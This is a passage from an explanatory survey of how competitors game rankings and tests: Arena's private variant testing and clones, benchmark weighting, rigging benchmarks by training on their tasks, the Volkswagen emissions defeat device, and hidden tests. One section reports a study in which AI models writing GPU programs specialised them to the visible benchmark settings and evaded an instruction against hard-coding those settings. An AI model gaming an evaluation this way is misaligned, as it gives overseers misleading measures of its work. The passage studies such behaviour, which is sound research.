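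The experiment with identical copies fits this too. Singh and colleagues wanted to show the effect of luck, and the 17-point gap between the copies was enough to pass four models. Arena pointed out that the copies' margins of error overlapped, and the gap is only slightly larger than one would expect from luck, but both facts are consistent with what the experiment was meant to show. The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference.

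*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, makes the same distinction between picking a better model and picking a luckier score. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The highest score will be about 35 points above the average of the ten. About 27 of those points are real, and the other 8 are luck that would disappear with fresh votes.

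Arena says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good defence of the 27 points if the developer releases the variant it tested and Arena's voters want the same things as the developer's other users. But a rival that tests only one variant cannot gain those points. Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large labs tested more because they developed more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI.

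The two sides also disagree less about open models than they seem to. Arena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% and put open models' share at 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, which is close to Arena's figure.

### What Arena has changed

Under its first new policy, published in May 2025, Arena marked a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel (LMArena, 2025). The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena also promised a public list of retired models. In September 2025 it replaced the label with "preliminary", which now applies to every model that developers test anonymously and then release. Arena no longer specifies how many fresh votes a model needs before the label is removed.

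Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants. Arena shares the results privately with the developer, who can withdraw a variant during the test. To get a leaderboard score before the official release, a developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This deals with the Llama 4 Maverick problem, but the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose the scores of rejected variants or how many there were.

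How well the "preliminary" label works depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a model gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 private votes and Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes, the score is still about 7 points too high. Using only the fresh votes would remove the bias. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards, without giving a reason.

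### Why copies pay even when every score is public

If Arena published every score, a developer could still enter several *clones*, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model under different names. Hays and colleagues show that the current ranking rewards this even when votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They assume that developers want the top entry on particular leaderboards, such as the one for all models or for open-weight models.

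A clone has two effects. The first, which Hays and colleagues call the *lottery-ticket effect*, is that the clone gets its own votes, so the developer has another chance of a lucky score. The second, the *new-competitor effect*, is that every other model also has to face the clone. This can slightly raise or lower any model's chance of winning, including the original's.

They prove that the lottery ticket is worth more if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, and if the original has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. The proof needs many votes to keep the new-competitor effect small. Votes also reduce luck, so the proof separately assumes that the race is still close enough for luck to decide it.

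Hays and colleagues estimated the gains by simulating new votes, taking Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities. A single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. The very best models also gained little, partly because they had few places left to climb.

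### Asking developers to rank their own models

Arena could try to detect clones, but a developer can disguise a copy with small changes, and Arena often can't inspect the model itself. Hays and colleagues propose *You-Rank-We-Rank*, a method that doesn't require identifying clones. Each developer ranks its own models, and Arena calculates scores from the votes as usual. Arena then lowers a model's score if it is higher than the score of any model the developer ranked above it.

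Suppose a developer ranks its models A, B and C in that order, and the best rival model scores 1,215.

| Model | Developer's ranking | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| B | 2 | 1,230 | 1,200 |
| C | 3 | 1,190 | 1,190 |

B would beat the rival under the current rules, but the correction lowers B's score to A's, so the rival wins. If A, B and C are clones, the developer's highest corrected score is always A's score, however lucky B and C are. The developer had to choose A without knowing which copy would do best, so entering clones gives it no extra chances at a lucky score.

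Taking the minimum is important because averaging would still reward cloning. ICML, a machine-learning conference, has tried a similar method in which authors rank their own papers, but it averages conflicting scores. With two clones, the votes agree with the developer's ranking half the time, and the developer keeps the higher score. The other half of the time, averaging would give both clones the mean of their scores, so the developer would still get half the usual gain from cloning. With the minimum, the developer gets the lower score in those cases, so cloning brings no gain on average.

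Hays and colleagues state that a developer can gain at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt{s}$ by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes would halve this limit. But the lemma behind the result gives the limit on the new-competitor effect as

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt m}+\frac{C_m}{\sqrt s},$$

where $m$ is the number of models, $C$ is a constant and $C_m$ depends on $m$. More votes don't shrink the first term, so the guarantee needs many models as well as many votes. Since the paper doesn't give values for the constants, its simulations are a better guide to what a developer could gain on Arena. They show almost no gain from cloning on average, though some models still rise by up to two places.

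The correction also makes the ranking more accurate if developers rank their models correctly. Hays and colleagues prove that it can't increase the largest error in the scores. In their simulations, the corrected order was often dozens of swaps closer to the true order, where a swap exchanges two neighbouring models. The corrected order remained more accurate for most levels of error in the developers' own rankings. It lost this advantage only when fixing those rankings would have taken about as many swaps as there were models.

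However, a developer may have reason to rank its models incorrectly. Suppose its closed model has a true score of 1,220 and its open-weight model has one of 1,210, but only the open-weight model can win a leaderboard. If the developer ranks them honestly and the closed model is unlucky and scores 1,190, the open-weight model falls to 1,190 too, so ranking the open-weight model first is safer.

Hays and colleagues suggest making the correction separately within each leaderboard, so that the closed model can't affect the open-weight ranking. They prove that a developer that enters each model once then does best by ranking its models honestly, whatever the number of votes. However, two models may appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking when there are enough votes to tell two models apart, which protects a good model if its developer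 misranks it.

None of these variants solves the problem on a live leaderboard, where new models keep arriving. A developer could enter a clone, see that it scored badly, and enter another one ranked above it. The first clone's bad score wouldn't limit the second one's, so the developer could keep entering clones until one scored well by luck. Arena could require developers to rank new models below their old ones, but a real improvement could then never score higher than the model it replaced.

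### Hidden tests need a register

You-Rank-We-Rank can't correct for private tests, because a developer that tests 27 variants privately and publishes one has only one model to rank. Hays and colleagues still consider private tests useful for helping developers rank their models correctly, but require the public score to come from new votes.

If the private votes count towards the public score, readers need to know how many variants the developer tested. Arena could require developers to register every variant before its first vote, and publish how many there were alongside the chosen variant's score. If a developer had tested 27 similar variants with 1,000 votes each, a reader could then tell that the best score was probably about 22 points too high.

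Singh and colleagues want Arena to go further and permanently publish every variant's score, which would show how much the variants differed as well as how many there were. But developers might then stop testing unfinished models, since a bad score would stay on the record. Publishing the scores under code names would reduce that risk.

They also recommend limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The highest score among three identical models with 1,000 votes each is only about 9 points too high. A developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds, so the limit has to cover all the variants a developer tests before a release. Singh and colleagues would apply the limit to each developer as a whole, because Arena can't check the type or size of a model that it reaches only over the internet.

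A register doesn't need to cover a developer's internal tests. If a developer uses its own testers to choose from 100 variants, the chosen one enters Arena with no votes, so luck in those tests can't raise its Arena score.

Arena could also charge for each entry, so that trying again costs money, as repeating a trial does for a drug firm. But a fee high enough to discourage Meta from entering 27 variants would probably also keep academic labs from entering at all.

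## How should a test weight its tasks when effort follows the score?

So far, a competitor's score has measured one thing, such as purchases per customer, but most jobs have several parts. The company in the marketing contest also wants customers who are satisfied and come back next year, but a two-week test mostly measures sales. An agency that wants to win will move its effort to the parts of the job that count toward its score.

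### When weak rewards are best

Economists call this the *multitask problem*. Holmstrom and Milgrom introduce it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) with the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

Suppose a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which the school can measure, and $t_2$ into higher-level thinking, which it can't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each point of the test result, which equals $t_1$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. One more unit of effort is worth $B_1$ to the school in the first task and $B_2$ in the second. The teacher's own cost of effort depends on both tasks. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ say how fast each task gets harder as the teacher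 does more of it, and $C_{12}$ says how much harder it gets when the teacher does more of the other. If $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, the best bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the value of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Let $B_1$, $B_2$, $C_{11}$, $C_{22}$ and $r\sigma^2$ all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other ($C_{12} = 0$), the best bonus is 0.5. If they compete for the teacher's time ($C_{12} = 0.5$), it falls to 0.29, and if doing one makes the other easier ($C_{12} = -0.5$), it rises to 0.86. If the tasks compete ($C_{12} = 0.5$) and higher-level thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

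This assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If they did none, the school would have nothing to protect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case. A contractor renovating a house can spend each hour on finishing by the deadline, which the owner can check, or on courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't measure. If the hours are interchangeable to the contractor, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to spend all of them on speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the owner does best to pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks.

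Fast-food chains fit this pattern. According to studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees paid at most 10% of sales to the chain, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profits. Franchisees bear the loss if they neglect the restaurant's long-term value, but managers don't, so a large bonus for this year's sales would be risky for the chain.

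A contest can't pay a fixed wage, because somebody has to win, but the company can make the prize smaller or split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and give strong rewards only for the first. The company could hold its contest for the adverts alone and pay somebody else a fixed fee to look after the customers.

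### A benchmark as a contract

AI developers compete on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks for AI models. The score is usually a plain average, so every item counts equally. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a contract between its designer and a developer, and works out which weights would do the most good.

The developer divides its effort between activities such as pretraining (the first stage of training, on very large amounts of text), supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model's own good answers). The list of efforts is $a$, and its cost is $\frac12 a^\top C a$. The item scores are

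$$y = Aa + \varepsilon,$$

where the matrix $A$ says how much each activity improves each item and the noise $\varepsilon$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The designer publishes the weighted score $v^\top y$. The developer wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk, so it maximises

$$v^\top A a - \tfrac12 a^\top C a - \tfrac r2 v^\top \Sigma v.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a^* = C^{-1}A^\top v$. The weights $v$ therefore produce average scores of $Mv$, where $M = AC^{-1}A^\top$ describes how easy the items are to improve, and the effort costs $\frac12 v^\top M v$. If $w$ lists what a point on each item is worth to society, the designer should maximise value minus effort and risk:

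$$w^\top M v - \tfrac12 v^\top M v - \tfrac r2 v^\top \Sigma v.$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ is $Mw - Mv - r\Sigma v$. It is zero at

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w,$$

which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula in different notation.

If no activity improves more than one item and the noise is independent, each item's weight is its value multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{improvability}}{\text{improvability} + \text{risk-adjusted noise}}.$$

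If two tasks each have a value of 1 and risk-adjusted noise of 1, but improvability of 4 and 1 respectively, the best weights are 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5. Extra weight on the second task would add as much risk for the developer as extra weight on the first, but would produce only a quarter of the improvement.

Equal weights do almost as well here if they are the right size. The weights 0.8 and 0.5 give a total of 1.85, and equal weights of 0.71 give 1.79. Equal weights of 1 give only 1.5, because they reward the developer too strongly for such noisy tasks. Without noise, or with a developer that doesn't mind risk, the best weights would be the values $w$, regardless of how hard the tasks were to improve.

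When training for one item affects another, the best weights also depend on that effect. Suppose that only the first of two items has value, each has improvability and risk-adjusted noise of 1, and the off-diagonal entry of $M$ is 0.5, so that weight on either item also improves the other. The best weights are then 0.47 on the first item and 0.13 on the second. The second item gets some weight because its score is further evidence of effort that also improves the first. If the entry were −0.5, so that progress on one item came at the expense of the other, the second item's weight would be −0.13.

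### What a large prize does to the weights

Most benchmarks are closer to contests than to contracts with one developer. Haupt and colleagues therefore extend the model to two identical developers, where the one with the higher score wins a prize. Multiplying all weights by ten doesn't change who wins, so only their proportions matter, and the size of the prize determines how hard the developers work.

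If the prize is large enough, they work harder than the result is worth, especially since only the winner's model goes into use. The designer can then reduce the waste by moving weight to tasks where effort achieves less. In the example with improvability of 4 and 1 (and a noise variance of 1 on each task), the formula gives these proportions:

| How much more winning is worth than losing | Easier task : harder task |
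|---|---|
| 1.7 | 8 : 5 |
| 2.5 | 1 : 1 |
| 4.1 | 4 : 7 |

A designer therefore can't choose good weights by looking only at the tasks. If a high rank brings in customers and investors, as it does on Arena, the weights that suit a single cautious developer could make competition among developers more wasteful.

### An audit of existing questions

Haupt and colleagues looked for rough measures of value, improvability and noise in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. It includes MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

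| What the formula needs | What they measured | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Whether workers want AI to do, or help with, the kinds of work a question relates to | Ratings from 1,500 workers |
| Improvability | Cost of the extra training that makes a right answer more likely | Versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, each with different training |
| Noise | How much results differ between training runs that vary only by chance | Eight runs of a model with 410 million parameters |

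Few questions matched what workers wanted from AI. An AI model linked each question to up to five work activities, such as analysing data or scheduling. When the model was used to identify the activities an AI would need to do the task alone, 6% of the links, weighted by importance, were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, and between 27% and 29% were to activities where they wanted little AI involvement. Each of the 52 mathematics questions in the sample was less valuable, on both scales, than at least one general-knowledge question.

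Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning 35.4%, and pretraining 14.3%. The median cost for the pretraining items was 29 times that for the fine-tuning items. HellaSwag was among the noisiest benchmarks, with about three times as much noise as MMLU even after an adjustment for difficulty.

Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights steer developers towards items that fine-tuning can improve, and that better weights would correct this. The claim about equal weights is plausible, but the claim about better weights doesn't follow from their main formula. When two items are equally valuable and equally noisy, the formula gives *more* weight to the one that is easier to improve. Giving more weight to the harder item would make sense only in a contest with a large prize.

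The shares also depend on rough prices. Haupt and colleagues put the cost of one fine-tuning example at $0.0002. But they quote a rate of $2.40 per million tokens (pieces of text), at which a 250-token example would cost $0.0006. Fine-tuning would then be the cheapest option less often. The estimates for single items are also very uncertain. One HellaSwag question ranks 1,489th by cost, with a 95% interval from 194th to 13,373rd.

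The measure of value is the most debatable part of the audit. It leaves out consumers, students, scientists and safety, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that mathematics questions are a poor use of a benchmark. It also depends on which AI model links questions to work activities. When Haupt and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2, the new ranking of questions correlated with the old one at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. They measured cost and noise with two models that are tiny by current standards, and they don't calculate the best weights for any actual benchmark. The audit is most useful for finding questions that look weak on all three measures.

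### Do shared leaderboards make developers alike?

If every developer faces the same weights, they might all put their effort into the same things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a game in which developers divide their investment between categories such as coding and creative writing. Each developer tries to maximize the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins, minus the cost of its investment. The outcome depends most on each developer's *production function*, which is how much ability it gets from each investment.

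Developers with the same production function have an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths. Under some stability conditions, developers with similar production functions end up with similar models. But suppose two developers have opposite strengths, and each is four times as productive in one of two equally weighted categories as in the other. For some costs, each invests only in its strong category, where it wins two thirds of the comparisons, and wins one third in the other. Neither gains by working on its weakness, because the same money achieves more in its strong category.

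Developers can invest in different activities and still produce models with almost identical profiles. In another example, one category has 65% of the weight. One developer invests only in one activity and its rival only in the other, but the models' profiles barely differ because both activities mainly improve the heavily weighted category.

Raman and colleagues examined what has happened in practice, using Arena's ratings in eight categories from March 2024 to September 2026. They subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average to show what each developer was unusually good or bad at. Of the 104 resulting differences, 29 had the same sign in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were always relatively strong in creative writing. Across all pairs of developers, these profiles of strengths and weaknesses were about as similar as expected by chance, though the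 differences between categories have recently become smaller.

Developers also caught up where they were behind. When a developer's gap to its best rival was 10 points larger, its next leading model tended to improve by about 4.8 points more. Correcting for noise in the scores barely changed this estimate. Noise could have inflated it, because a model with an unluckily low score looks both far behind and easy to improve on.

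Models have converged more clearly in overall performance than in their strengths and weaknesses. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the first model's lead over the 10th shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. A longer list of models can account for part of this, because the 10th best of 400 is usually closer to the top than the 10th best of 100. Use has also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. The effective number of developers, which gives more weight to those with a larger share of use, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

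The fear that one leaderboard would make all models interchangeable has not come true so far. Their performance has converged, but Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused this. Developers also copy one another's methods and buy similar chips, and they might have caught up without any public ranking.

### How many tasks does it take to top a ranking?

A developer can also train directly on a benchmark's tasks to improve its rank. How many tasks it needs depends on how the benchmark combines them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat this as a problem of election fraud, in which the tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and training on a task bribes a voter to put the developer's model first. They compare four ranking rules:

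- The *mean* ranks models by their average score across tasks.
- The *median* ranks them by their middle score.
- *Mean win rate* takes the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, and averages these shares.
- *Pairwise majority* puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. On each, the leader scores 70% and beats 95% of the models, while a challenger scores 60% and beats 60% of them. Suppose also that training on a task raises the challenger's score there to 100%, a gain of 40 points. If the benchmark ranks models by mean score, the challenger starts 10 × 10 = 100 points behind in total, so training on three tasks is enough to catch up. If the benchmark ranks them by mean win rate, the average share of models beaten, the challenger still gains 40 points per task but starts 10 × 35 = 350 points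 behind, so it needs nine. A small gap in scores can be a large gap in rank when many models have similar scores.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest sufficient number of tasks for each of 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median for all models and for the quarter with the highest average scores.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects), all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks), all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
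|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

The figures for the top quarter matter most, because those developers have the best chance of coming first. On MMLU, such a developer typically needs six or seven of the 57 subjects when the test is scored by the mean, but 21 when it is scored by mean win rate.

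Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and doesn't affect any others. In practice, the gain may be smaller or the training may lower scores on other tasks, and the developer would then have to train on more tasks. Training on one subject may also help with a related one, which would reduce the number of tasks needed. The comparison between rules is therefore more reliable than the numbers themselves.

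They also prove that finding the least-effort set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because their calculations for both benchmarks took at most two hours on a laptop.

Mean win rate has its own drawback, because a model's score depends on which other models are in the ranking. HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates models on many benchmarks, started with mean win rate but used mean scores for a new ranking in 2025, partly for this reason. Suppose model A beats model B on one task and B beats A on another, so they tie. A's developer then enters a clone that is slightly worse than A on both tasks but still beats B on the first. A now wins three of its four comparisons and B wins two of its four, so A comes first. The clone would not have changed either model's mean score.

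## Does it help to hide the test or to prepare everyone alike?

A developer can train on a benchmark's tasks only if it knows roughly what they are. The experimenter could hide the tasks, or give every competitor the same preparation so that knowing them is less of an advantage. The problem is older than AI benchmarks, and the best-known case involves cars.

### The car that recognised its test

Regulators used to measure a car's emissions only in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected this test. The software monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. If the readings matched the test, the car ran its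 emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to settings that released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted this and said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

In the marketing contest, each agency delivers the same version to all its customers, whereas Volkswagen delivered one version to the regulator and another to everybody else. Testing a thousand more Volkswagen cars in the laboratory would therefore have given the same false result.

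Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by putting portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. California's regulator followed up with its own tests and pressed Volkswagen until it confessed.

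Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The EU had begun preparing the road test before the scandal. Traffic, weather and route vary from one drive to the next, so a manufacturer can't tune a car to a known schedule of speeds. The variation also makes the results less precise, so the EU at first let new models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and about 1.5 times from 2020. National authorities now also have to check cars already on sale. But a valid road test has to stay within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car could still pollute more outside them.

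### When to announce the questions

A road test comes close to observing the job itself, but most tests can cover only a small part of the job, and the experimenter has to decide whether to tell competitors which part. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this choice to policing a long road with few officers. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers slow down along the whole road, or nowhere if the risk of a fine is too small to deter them.

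The same argument applies to an exam. Suppose a course has $n$ topics, the exam asks about $m$ of them, each right answer is worth $R$ to a student, and learning a topic costs the student $c$. If the school announces the topics, the student learns those $m$ topics as long as $c < R$. If the school draws them at random and keeps them secret, each topic has only an $m/n$ chance of coming up, so the student learns all $n$ topics if

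$$c < \frac{m}{n}R$$

and none otherwise. With 100 topics, 20 questions and a reward of 10 per right answer, studying a topic for a secret exam is worth 2 on average.

| Student's cost of learning a topic | Topics learned for an announced exam | Topics learned for a secret exam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

Lazear therefore recommends secrecy for people who learn easily and announcements for people who find learning hard. To get the second student to study for a secret exam, the school would have to raise the reward above 25 or ask more than 50 questions.

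This argument is about effort, but an experimenter who wants to measure ability has another reason to prefer secrecy, because both students would get full marks in the announced exam while knowing only a fifth of the course. Randomly selected questions give an unbiased estimate of how much a student knows, although with 20 questions the standard error would be about 10 percentage points for a student who knows half the topics.

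Customer satisfaction is expensive to measure, so the company in the marketing contest could interview a random sample of customers, say one in 50. If it didn't reveal in advance which ones, an agency couldn't improve its score by looking after only those customers. But the interviews would have to count for enough in the final score, or the agency would do best by neglecting all its customers.

### Programs that learned the benchmark

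Hiding the questions doesn't help much if competitors can keep trying and see how they score. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested this with three AI models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) that wrote programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a change to a program, and the test system measured the new version's speed in a few settings and kept it if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the final program in a setting that the search hadn't used.

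The models improved the score by at least 5% in 53 runs, but in 16 (30%) the gain did not carry over to the new setting. In two of the 16, the hardware was already running at nearly full speed, which left no room for a gain. The other 14 programs suited the benchmark better than the task. In one task, every visible setting used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast routine for degree 2 and left the general routine slow. The program became eight times as fast in the visible settings but 10% slower than the original on degree 3.

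The models exploited the test without being asked to. The rule that kept whatever scored higher was enough to cause this, although the model's own explanation described degree 2 as "the benchmark case". A written rule didn't prevent it. The instructions prohibited building the settings into the program as constants, so the program read the degree while running and chose the fast routine if it was 2.

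The instructions for three other tasks accidentally revealed the hidden setting. Some models then wrote a special routine for that setting too, and passed. When Gallego repeated these tasks without revealing the setting, the models no longer wrote the routines that depended on knowing it. One program's speed in the hidden setting fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. But models could still guess a hidden setting that came from a short list of industry standards. Grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 worked better as hidden settings, because the models had prepared for powers of two.

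Gallego also proves a limit on how far such a search can inflate a score. Suppose the test has $N$ cases drawn independently at random, scores can vary over a range $B$, and the competitor receives $k$ bits of feedback in total, where one bit is an answer such as "better" or "not better". With 95% probability, the final score exceeds the program's true average by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2N}},$$

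which grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/N}$. Ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback would require about 530 test cases to keep the inflation below a tenth of the range. If the competitor saw the full numerical results for three settings in every round, the guarantee would require about 67,000 cases. With the three cases of a typical task in the study, it guarantees nothing at all.

The limit can't be much lower in general. Gallego proves that if a program can recognise individual test cases, a competitor can use yes-or-no feedback alone to inflate its score at this same rate without improving the program. An experimenter can therefore protect a hidden test by giving less feedback as well as by adding cases. The 30% figure is less certain than the mathematics, since Gallego ran each model once per task on a single type of chip. When he repeated three of the runs, one of the original gains did not recur.

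### A simulation of private benchmarks

A *holdout* is test material that the experimenter keeps from competitors until scoring them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to see what happens when benchmarks switch from public questions to private holdouts. Six AI developers compete for customers over 40 rounds. Language models play the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the investors, and fixed rules determine everything else. Each developer's product has a level in each of six skills, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. Benchmark scores and customer satisfaction are both weighted averages of those levels, but the weights for satisfaction reflect what customers need.

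When all 13 benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap between scores and satisfaction was smaller on ten of them and larger on three: clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. On each of these three, the gap was larger in all ten pairs of runs.

This happened because the private questions measured a different mix of skills. Dave and colleagues assume that the private version of a benchmark puts less weight on its main skill and more on the others. Suppose a product's level is 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A public clinical benchmark weighted 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning gives it a score of 0.605. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the product is no more useful to a doctor. With the opposite public weights, the score would fall from 0.695 to 0.65. If both public scores were already too high, switching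 to private questions would make the clinical score more misleading and the other less so.

Secrecy itself contributed little. When the private questions had the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues also ran the simulation with developers that followed simple rules, then rescored the finished products with the other set of weights. Rescoring alone reproduced between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap, so the developers had barely changed what they built.

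The simulation therefore can't show whether a holdout would stop real developers from gaming a benchmark. Dave and colleagues assumed both the weights and the customers' needs, and they present the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. But the simulation does give evaluators a reason to check whether the hidden questions measure the publicly described mixture of skills.

### The same preparation for every model

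An experimenter can also accept that competitors prepare for the test and try to make their preparation equal. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of AI models may look better than another only because its developer trained it on more material resembling the test. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, a method now known as *train-before-test*.

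Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same examples, up to 50,000, then ranked the models by score. They used *Kendall's tau* to measure how well the rankings from two benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the preparation to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

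Even when benchmarks agree on how to rank fine-tuned models, the rankings can be wrong, because the benchmarks might all simply measure how well a model responds to fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well the models predicted recent text from Wikipedia and other sites, which could not have been in their training data. For models without instruction training (which teaches a model to follow requests), the results agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-trained models, the average was only 0.51.

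The improvement may be somewhat smaller on other benchmarks, because Zhang and colleagues left out six where fine-tuning went wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the study can't show how well the method works for the leading commercial models.

Train-before-test also serves a different purpose from an ordinary benchmark. It helps a company choose which model to fine-tune for its own work. For a company that will use a model without further training, Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary tests.

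### Does preparation remove the reason to train for the test?

If the evaluator is going to train everybody anyway, developers may have less reason to do it themselves. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The evaluator first announces how many steps of training, $\Delta$, it will give every model. Each developer $i$ then chooses how many steps $e_i$ to add for the benchmark, and receives

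$$R_{\text{rank}} - c(e_i),$$

where $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the value of its place in the ranking and $c$ is the cost of the training. The developers know how good the underlying models are, but the evaluator doesn't.

Suppose two developers are competing, first place is worth 100 more than second, and each training step costs 1. Without shared preparation, the weaker model needs 18 steps to overtake the stronger one, so its developer gains 82 by training. The stronger developer then trains a little to get its place back. Both keep adding steps until overtaking would cost the weaker developer more than 100, at which point it gives up. The stronger developer no longer needs all its training, so it cuts back, and the weaker one can profitably start again.

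Chen and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which each developer does a fixed amount of training for the benchmark if, for any two neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth. They summarise this as showing that no Nash equilibrium exists, but the theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which developers choose at random. If overtaking always costs at least as much as it gains, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trains for the benchmark and the ranking is correct.

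Shared preparation can move the developers from the first situation to the second, because further training helps less and less. In a simple case of the learning curve that Chen and colleagues use, the two models learn equally fast and have the same maximum score. If the weaker one needs $e_0$ steps to overtake without preparation, it needs

$$e_0(1+\Delta)$$

steps after $\Delta$ steps of shared preparation. In the example, five steps would raise the cost of overtaking from 18 to 108, which is more than first place is worth. Preparation works even better if the stronger model also learns faster.

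Chen and colleagues estimated these curves for five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. Without preparation, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. But they trained the models for only 3,000 steps, so the larger figure depends on extending the curves more than a hundredfold beyond the data.

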